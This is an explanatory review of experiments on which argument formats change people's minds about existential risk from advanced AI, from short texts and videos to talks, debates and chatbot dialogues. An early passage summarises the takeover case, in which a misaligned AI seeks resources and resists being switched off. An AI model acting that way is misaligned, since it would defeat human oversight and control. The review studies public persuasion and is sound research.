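# Which Formats of Argument Change Minds About Risks from Advanced AI

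## The formats, and how a change of mind is measured

People who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity have tried to convince others through essays, books, videos, question-and-answer websites, public debates, private conversations and, more recently, chatbots. Each of these is a format, a way of delivering an argument, as distinct from the argument's content. Psychologists and political scientists can test by experiment whether the format affects what people believe. Few of their experiments concern AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments in which canvassers talk to voters at the door, students draw diagrams of arguments, or language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) argue about tax and immigration.

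The audience for the argument has grown quickly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

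### What people are asked to believe

The argument runs roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work, and competition gives them strong reasons to continue. They train these systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and nobody has a reliable method for making a trained system pursue the goals its makers intended (the alignment problem). More money, computing power and influence would usually help a system with other goals achieve them, and being switched off would usually hinder it, so it would have a reason to resist human control. If it were capable enough, it would succeed, and the result would be human extinction or, in the words of 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". The research group AI Impacts lists ten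 arguments for such an outcome, some of which don't assume an AI with goals of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reviewer for Lawfare, a law and security publication, judged the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

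A reader can accept some steps in a chain of reasoning and doubt others, and the probabilities of the steps multiply. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 33% for the whole chain. If a good argument then raises one step from 80% to 90%, the total rises only to 37%, so a person may fully accept a point and still barely change their conclusion.

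### Four formats

A linear essay or video is a static message that everyone receives unchanged. The 80,000 Hours article and the Yudkowsky and Soares book are examples. Experimenters often use much shorter messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people read a 200-word persuasive message. A single written reply with no further exchange also counts as static.

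In a branching explainer, readers choose their own question or objection and get a prewritten answer. Lukas Trötzmüller and Vael Gates built one about AI risk, *AI Safety Arguments*, based mostly on Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers. Most chapters open with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. A reader who disagrees picks one of several objections, reads a counterargument, marks it as plausible or not, and returns to the start of the chapter. Trötzmüller and Gates worried that the format might create resistance, because readers have few options to choose from and then face a lot of text meant to counter their choice.

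A larger example is AISafety.info, a site started by Rob Miles, which had 280 answers online at the time of *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. One newcomer who tried it stopped at the opening claim that AI systems were growing "increasingly capable" and asked what they were capable of. In a conversation, the other person could have answered immediately.

Human conversation ranges from a chat between friends to months of correspondence between experts. Deep canvassing has the strongest experimental record of any kind of conversation. The canvasser talks with someone for about ten minutes, on the doorstep or by phone, listening without judging and exchanging personal stories. A trained canvasser has to talk to each person individually.

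In an AI dialogue, a language model argues for a position in live text and answers what the person writes. Hackenburg and Tappin's team ran the largest set of these dialogues, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants had to complete two turns and could continue to ten; on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. But they were paid volunteers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is the harder part, and an experiment that pays for attention cannot measure that.

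### Four outcomes

"Changing someone's mind" about AI risk can mean at least four things, and a format that produces one may not produce the others.

The narrowest measure is the probability of catastrophe, or P(doom), which is the chance a person gives to advanced AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI researchers answered a question of this sort in a 2023 survey, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for an audience at Harvard. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures, so a few people changing their answers a lot can shift a study's average.

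These numbers are also rough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but that he told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Measuring change in percentage points can also mislead. An argument that doubles the odds takes a person from 50% to 67%, but takes someone who began at 1% only to about 2%, so the same argument looks far more effective with the first person.

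General concern is easier to ask about but vaguer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This doesn't show how likely they thought that was, since someone could be very concerned about a 2% chance.

Policy support is another separate measure. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Since 25% had little or no concern about human survival and only 14% withheld support for the standards, at least 11% of Americans must support the standards while having little or no concern about survival. They may have other reasons, such as the risk of people using AI to do harm, which concerned 52% of respondents more than autonomous AI agents did.

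Action means a donation, a vote, a call to a legislator or a change of career. It takes money, time or effort, and researchers can sometimes observe it directly. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used YouTube watch histories, donation choices and official turnout records alongside participants' self-reports.

### From raw scores to a treatment effect

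If readers are more worried about AI after reading an essay than before, something other than the essay may be the cause. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Researchers who surveyed readers before and after an essay in the week of Coxon's resignation could have attributed the effect of the news to the essay. To rule this out, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the essay, or a control group, which does not. Both groups live through the same news, so the news should not account for a difference between them.

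Random assignment leaves the groups slightly unequal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) divided 1,500 people among three groups whose average attitudes began at 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Individual answers varied so widely (a standard deviation of about 25 points) that chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size. But a two-point gap is as large as some of the differences between formats that researchers hope to detect, so they measure attitudes before the treatment and adjust for them.

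People who are asked the same question twice may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs and found little cause for concern. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

The last requirement is a delayed follow-up, because a month after the conversation a person may have forgotten the arguments or heard the other side. Researchers question both groups again after some weeks. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect they still measure at that point.

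In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with the statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Researchers then randomly assign half of them to a dialogue about AI risk and the other half to a dialogue about gardening.

| Average agreement | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk dialogue | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Gardening dialogue (control) | 41 | 43 | 44 |

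The treated group rose by 12 points and the control group, which heard nothing about AI, rose by 2, so the treatment effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. (Without the "before" column, the researchers would have compared 52 with 43 and reported 9.) After a month, the treated group was 7 points above its starting level and the control group was 3 above its own, which leaves an effect of 4. Persistence is therefore 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, whereas using the treated group alone would give 7 ÷ 12, or 58%.

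The same subtraction can reveal a backfire, a change in the opposite direction from the one the message argued for. If the treated group had risen by 1 point while the control group rose by 2, the dialogue would have pushed people slightly away from its conclusion even though their raw scores went up. An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average change of ten points could mean that everybody shifted by ten, or that a fifth of the group shifted by fifty and the rest didn't move.

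People who drop out can distort these measurements, especially if the annoyed ones leave. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants in the Hackenburg experiments left after assignment, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. The team reran its analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their minds at all, and the main results held.

Participants may also guess what the researcher wants to hear and oblige, which psychologists call a demand effect. To test this, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. On average, telling them made no detectable difference to the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis worked only some of the time. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*,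 also concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally addresses it.

That is reassuring about the anonymous online surveys Mummolo and Peterson studied, but less so about live formats. They note that demand effects in laboratories arise mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, and a canvasser on the doorstep or a speaker at a public talk gives many such cues. To avoid this, researchers can have someone else ask the questions later, or they can record what people do.

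### Why format might matter

There are several rival explanations for why a conversation might move people further than an essay, and later sections test them against experiments.

One idea is that conversation makes people think harder. This draws on the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Elaboration means how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue. On the central route, people weigh the arguments on their merits, while on the peripheral route they rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker. Which route dominates depends on motivation (whether the issue matters to them) and ability (whether they know enough to follow the arguments and can do so without distraction). The model predicts that changes of mind by the central route last longer,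 guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counterarguments.

A conversation plausibly raises both motivation and ability, because a person who has to reply cannot skim and can ask about anything unclear. But if people find the arguments weak, thinking harder will produce mostly unfavourable thoughts, and the model predicts a lasting shift away from the position being argued. Not all psychologists accept the two routes. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) describes a rival, the unimodel, in which people use a single process of inference for both arguments and cues.

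Another explanation is tailoring. A conversation partner can respond to the objection a person raises, whereas an essayist has to guess it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that a rehearsed argument can still persuade a reflective listener, but that a tailored one should do better. Tailoring can also mean adjusting the pitch to someone's age and politics, and an experiment on that does not establish whether answering their objections works. Branching explainers can help test this because they answer the objection a reader chooses without any conversation. If dialogue worked only by answering objections, a good explainer should be nearly as persuasive as a good dialogue.

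Format might also affect how defensive people become. According to the persuasion knowledge model, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or reinterpret the message. Deep canvassers try to avoid this by listening first. Trötzmüller and Gates feared that their explainer would make readers defensive. A chatbot could make people less defensive if it seems to have no stake in the matter, or more defensive if it seems to be working for whoever set it up.

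The simplest explanation is that conversations deliver more relevant information. Nine minutes of dialogue can hold many more facts than a 200-word message, so an experiment that compares the two varies the amount of information along with the format. A fairer test would give readers an essay containing the same facts as the conversation. Even then, the reason for the effect could remain unclear. Petty and Cacioppo count the number of arguments among the peripheral cues, so a chatbot that presents a lot of evidence might persuade someone who examines none of it.

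## Survey experiments with texts and videos about AI risk

One cheap way to test an argument about AI risk is to ask people online the same question before and after they read it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four such polls from 2024, which surveyed about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant gave their P(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their P(doom) again.

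Ten of the arguments came from the group's published list and were only a few lines long. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and AI will in effect be a species with superior abilities, so AI will dominate humans. The eleventh was a control argument about music.

### How far a few lines move P(doom)

In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same P(doom) after reading as before, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Across the ten real arguments, the average P(doom) rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

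This is a weak result. In a group of 500, it means roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down. If the arguments had no effect and each of those 175 people was equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The 1.3 points are also a raw before-and-after change, without subtracting any change among the people who read about music. AI Impacts called the polls "small and scrappy" and warned that it had done no careful analysis or error checking.

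Some of the movement was noise caused by the way people had to answer. AI Impacts had some participants type a number into a text box, some drag a slider, and some choose from buttons that each covered a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice without remembering it.

People who answered by clicking a button for a range changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, even though a small shift in opinion usually leaves a person inside the same range. AI Impacts converted each button to roughly the geometric mean of its range, so the 1–5% button counted as about 2% and the 5–25% button as about 11%. Moving from the first button to the second therefore counted as a rise of 9 points, seven times the average effect of an argument.

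The buttons also lowered people's answers before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that seeing buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. Across all formats, the average starting P(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%. Anyone comparing P(doom) figures from surveys with different answer formats could easily mistake an effect of the format for a difference of opinion.

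### Compelling arguments and changed minds

AI Impacts introduced the control text with the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only argument was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising P(doom), about where a control should rank, but third from the top for how compelling respondents found it.

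Readers may have been rating whether the text made sense, and the claim that AI will contribute to music does make sense. They were not rating how much reason the text gave them to fear AI. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the ratings followed the changes in P(doom) only loosely. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. A high "compellingness" score is therefore poor evidence that an argument changes beliefs.

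The changes in P(doom) are a better guide to which arguments work, but the ranking is rough because each argument had only about 45 readers. The arguments that raised P(doom) most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to impose futures that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the development of dangerous tools, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents came next.

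The appeal to expert opinion did worst. The text gave 5% as an example of the chance experts put on extinction, but half the participants had started at 11% or higher, so they had a good reason to lower their estimates. The same sentence might have raised the P(doom) of someone who started at 1%.

Advocates often test messages with the kind of preference scores that the music argument gives reason to doubt. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team came from the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages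 and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

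The ranking can't support such a broad conclusion. MaxDiff makes people pick the best and worst messages, so one theme has to finish last even if all six would persuade them. The team did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after, had no control group and did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often.

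The paper also argues at length against extinction messages before presenting its test. It claims that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers outside their experience. It concedes that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

The ranking may still help campaigners choose a petition's headline. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will produce safety testing and independent audits that also reduce catastrophic risks, though they admit that it could lead only to measures such as age limits on chatbots. But a message about jobs doesn't give people a reason to think that AI could cause human extinction. Campaigners may be able to combine the two subjects. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story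 that begins with jobs and harm to children and ends with future catastrophe.

Asking people directly whether a text changed their mind has its own problems. Noah Wilson tried this in a pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts, then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risk and their support for federal regulation. One text covered expert views, one described AI systems that take their goals literally, one gave an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story about humans gradually losing control. Afterwards 79% reported more concern, including 21% who were "much more concerned".

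In the AI Impacts poll, only 20% of readers had raised their P(doom). Wilson's texts were longer, which may explain some of the gap, but Wilson's question probably explains more. To answer it accurately, people have to remember how concerned they were before reading. Someone already worried may just report being worried, and someone who has read three minutes of warnings can easily guess the expected answer. There was also no control group to show how many people would report more concern after reading about something else.

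Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, took the results to confirm that short texts can shift public opinion. Wilson's evidence included a "medium" effect size of 0.228 for concern. But this statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and it would be the same if all four had raised concern by a much larger or smaller amount. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest and the text about literal goals lowest, but four equally effective texts would differ at least this much by chance about 18% of the time.

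### Unanswered counterarguments

The first AI Impacts poll had the opposite result from the main round. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls.

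AI Impacts thinks the cause was a list of counterarguments under each argument. Below the second species argument, for instance, readers saw the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly come to dominate them, with no reply to it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, P(doom) rose on average.

Research on two-sided messages offers an explanation. A refutational message presents the other side's objections and answers them, while a non-refutational one, the format used in the first AI Impacts poll, leaves them unanswered. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, compared both kinds with one-sided messages, using 17 messages to check the result of an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments). Refutational messages persuaded people most,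 followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational ones.

More recent work suggests that the differences are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average difference, measured as a correlation (r) where 0 means that both versions persuaded equally well, was −0.002. This average combines two-sided messages that answer the objections with ones that don't. Those that don't had a statistically significant average disadvantage, but it was no bigger than about 0.05.

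A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 2.5 points. Since the one-sided arguments raised P(doom) by 1.3 points, a penalty of this size could turn a small rise into a small fall. It is harder to see how it would make three times as many people lower their estimates as raise them.

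Nobody has tested this explanation on AI risk. AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments or not, and the round that showed the reversal had very few respondents. A simpler possibility is that readers found the objections good. The second species argument came with three, and a reader who weighed both sides could reasonably end up less worried. A reader who commented on the polls suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect of the objections or reverse the direction again. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning readers to the same AI argument with no objections, with answered objections or with unanswered ones.

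### Longer material, with and without a control group

The AI Impacts arguments were so short that their weak effect may not be a good guide to the effect of a full article. The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, written by Alexia Georgiadis in 2023, used real news articles and videos. Each of ten groups of 50 American and Dutch participants saw one item. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This 6.8-point rise was five times the one AI Impacts found.

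Longer and more polished material is one possible reason for the gap, but the two groups also asked different questions. AI Impacts asked what would follow if humanity developed very advanced AI, and set no deadline. The Observatory had no control group, and one of its measures could not show a backfire because Georgiadis recorded "no effect" for any participant whose estimate fell. The Observatory also campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, so it was testing the kind of material it promotes. Its result dates from 2023, when the argument was new to many people. A reader in late 2026 has probably met the argument before and may change their estimate less.

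*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also used published articles, and mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, the team, led from New York University, gave 718 Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions with and without such wording. The wording made little or no difference.

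To check that reading could shift opinions at all within one session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms. One excerpt warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Ninety-seven readers of this packet remained after the team excluded people who failed a reading test.

These readers came away with a worse view of AI's impact on society and less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about societal impact were roughly 147,000 times more likely if readers had changed their views than if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more likely. The evidence favoured little or no change in views on whether AI would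 replace human workers.

The outcome closest to the argument about AI risk was loss of human control. One question asked people whether they agreed that humans might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The sample of 97 readers was too small to tell a meaningful change from none. The packet made people think worse of AI, but it is unclear whether it made them more likely to believe the central claim.

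Hou and colleagues judged the Doomsday packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after reading it. This matters most for safety testing, because they asked one set of questions on the topic before the packet and a different set afterwards, without varying which set came first. If the second set prompted gloomier answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people read. The single question on societal impact does not have this problem. The 718 readers of the neutral packets answered the same surveys, so subtracting their change would have helped to separate the effect of the packet from the effect of the questions. The team published its data, so anyone could still make this comparison.

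For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI risk, and the fourth served as a control. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

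The fearful article raised people's assessment of existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Because this experiment had a control group, it is better evidence than the Observatory's before-and-after figures that an article can raise perceived risk.

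The article that raises perceived risk most may have no advantage in winning support for regulation. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Fear, however, was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

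Johanna's explanation is that readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation would work better, which made up for its being less frightening. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Johanna randomly assigned the articles but could only ask people about their emotions and trust in the article, and someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may report both more fear and more support for a pause. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so another difference between the texts could be responsible. Johanna warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the comparison with the control group does not depend on the explanation.

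*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about the harm AI is doing now. This is evidence against the common worry that talk of extinction distracts individual readers from present harms. The review leaves open whether such talk shifts the attention of governments and funders.

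Researchers at Cornell University have registered a survey experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, and plan to include 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group.

### Video against text

The Existential Risk Observatory found that its videos raised extinction estimates by 4.8 points more than its articles did. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to the medium either, because the videos and articles also differed in content, author and length. One of the videos, for example, was a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. A fair test would keep the words the same and change only the medium.

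Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues ran that test on political messages in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). Using 72 video clips, they had 7,609 Americans watch a clip, read a detailed transcript of one, or do neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video. Video's advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller. It was at most about as large as the effect of the text itself, so video might at best have roughly doubled a small effect.

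The first finding, that video makes people more confident a politician really said something, may matter less for AI risk than for politics because there is no footage of a future catastrophe. Footage of present AI systems misbehaving might make people more confident that the misbehavior happened, but Wittenberg and colleagues did not test messages about AI.

A small average advantage for video would be typical of choices about presentation. O'Keefe and Hoeken collected 30 meta-analyses of choices that a writer or campaigner might make, covering 1,149 studies. For each meta-analysis, they calculated the average difference in persuasiveness and a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would plausibly fall.

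| Choice | Comparisons | Average r | Plausible range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Text with pictures rather than text alone | 20 | 0.056 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Story rather than no story | 34 | 0.067 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong rather than weak threat | 48 | 0.100 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

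For 28 of the 30 choices the range included zero, so the version that was better on average could easily do worse in the next study. For example, a strong threat beats a weak one on average, but a campaigner who decides to frighten people because of Johanna's result might find that the next frightening article does worse than a mild one. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that these figures only compare versions of a message with each other, so there can be no difference between two versions that are both very persuasive.

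The amount of evidence was one of the two exceptions. Messages with more evidence did better by a little under half a standard deviation on average, and the plausible range for the effect in a new study was entirely above zero. (The other exception was a sales technique in which the persuader says something confusing and then reframes the request.) The studies were not about AI, and adding a fifth statistic to an article may do less than adding the first. But if the result also applies to AI risk, it supports the idea that conversations persuade people partly by giving them more information.

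## Before-and-after measurements at talks, debates and focus groups

People also hear the case for AI risk at lectures and public debates. Organisers rarely have a control group. At most, they ask the audience the same question before and after the event.

### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard summarising the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

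Kestin and Soares published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Attendees answered anonymously on their phones, choosing among seven ranges for their P(doom) if companies went on developing AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 did not change.

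Chance is a poor explanation for this. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 8,000 such events. Outside news is a poor explanation too, because only about an hour passed between the surveys. Something at the event probably raised the answers.

The arguments may not have caused the higher estimates, though. Demand effects are a particular worry at a live talk, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces but does not remove the pressure to give a higher number. They point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of real changes in belief. But a sympathetic crowd might also make people more confident. A follow-up a few weeks later, away from the crowd, would have helped to distinguish real changes in belief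 from the crowd's influence, but they did not do one.

The missing answers may also inflate the average rise. Forty people took the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because the talk did not impress them. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title may be more willing than most to accept its argument, so the result is a poor guide to how the same talk would affect a random group of Americans. Soares, who has spent years trying to persuade people of this view, was both the speaker and an author of the study.

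The Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise is close to the rise that the Existential Risk Observatory found with news articles and videos. But the Observatory's participants started from much lower estimates, so their odds rose by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about 1.3 for the Harvard audience. By that rough measure, an hour with one of the book's authors raised estimates less than a single article or video did, although neither study had a control group and their questions differed.

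The most interesting result is how the change varied with what people had already heard about the topic.

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.)

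Among those who had heard a little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point does not explain the experts' response.

The most likely reason is that the arguments were new to the newcomers. People who had read the book or followed the debate had already adjusted their estimates, and had little reason to adjust them further on hearing the same points again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to judge the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. That would explain a fall in the experts' estimates, but two people are very little evidence of a fall. It could even be luck that none of the experts raised their estimates. If they had been as likely to do so as the people who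 had heard "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

Another weakness is that the surveys measured prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might report having known only "a little" beforehand, which would put the people who changed most into the least familiar group.

The Harvard study has a more basic limit as evidence about format. Its surveys came only at the start and the end, so nobody can separate the effect of the talk from that of the conversation or the audience's questions. Most of the audience also watched the conversation without taking part. Kestin could raise an objection on their behalf, but a listener with a different objection could raise it only if they got the microphone.

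### Votes at a debate

Soares had the last word on each counterargument at Harvard, whereas opponents in a formal debate get equal time. On 22 June 2023, Munk Debates, which asks its audience to vote before and after each debate, held one on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

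At the start of the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system seems to have broken down at the end, so the audience had to send the second vote by email, according to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. An early figure for final support was 61%, and the organiser later posted 64%. Von Wendt also counted the hands visible behind the stage during a show of hands and got almost a tie. Nobody knows how many people voted by email or whether they were typical of the audience.

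Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that support for the motion officially fell by 3 points and the opponents won. In a notice a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3 points is the net change, and far more people could have switched. The result would have been the same if 20% of the audience had moved against the motion and 17% had moved in favour.

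Random switching tends to shrink the larger side, so a small net loss for that side isn't evidence that its opponents argued better. If one in ten people on each side switched for no particular reason, the supporters would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, which would take them from 67% to 63.6%, almost exactly the official result.

Von Wendt, who expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, offered several explanations for their loss. One was that Melanie Mitchell and LeCun used familiar points, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, whereas the case for AI risk takes longer to explain. Another was that LeCun seemed moderate next to Melanie Mitchell, who dismissed the risk altogether. Von Wendt says these are guesses, and the votes are too weak as evidence to show which is right. One reader of von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Melanie Mitchell had the best points but moved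 towards Bengio because only his were new. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the pattern at Harvard.

*Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (Gordon Mitchell, 2015) describes how student debaters in the early 20th century gave audiences paper ballots to record shifts of opinion. Before-and-after votes from debates about AI risk are hard to find. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira argued with a series of challengers that AI will probably cause human extinction. The audience voted only on when the next challenger should take over, according to *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (Shapira, 2026). They could have voted to replace a challenger because the argument was bad or because it had gone on too long.

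### What a dial test measures

Before-and-after surveys show whether an audience's views changed but not which part of the message changed them. To find out, campaigners often use a dial test, which *Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes. A group of up to about 25 people watches or listens to a message, and each person holds a dial marked from 0 to 100. They start at 50 and turn the dial throughout to rate one quality, such as how much they trust the speaker. Software records the dials at short intervals, often every second, and plots the group's average as a line. If the line drops when the speaker mentions a particular person, the researcher can ask the group about it afterwards.

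Dial ratings are useful for editing a script, but they show how people feel about a sentence while they hear it, not necessarily whether it changes what they believe. Gordon Mitchell cites the researcher John Baggaley, who once had to stop a television producer from firing a presenter over poor moment-by-moment ratings. Viewers did not enjoy watching the presenter, but they might still have been learning from the programme.

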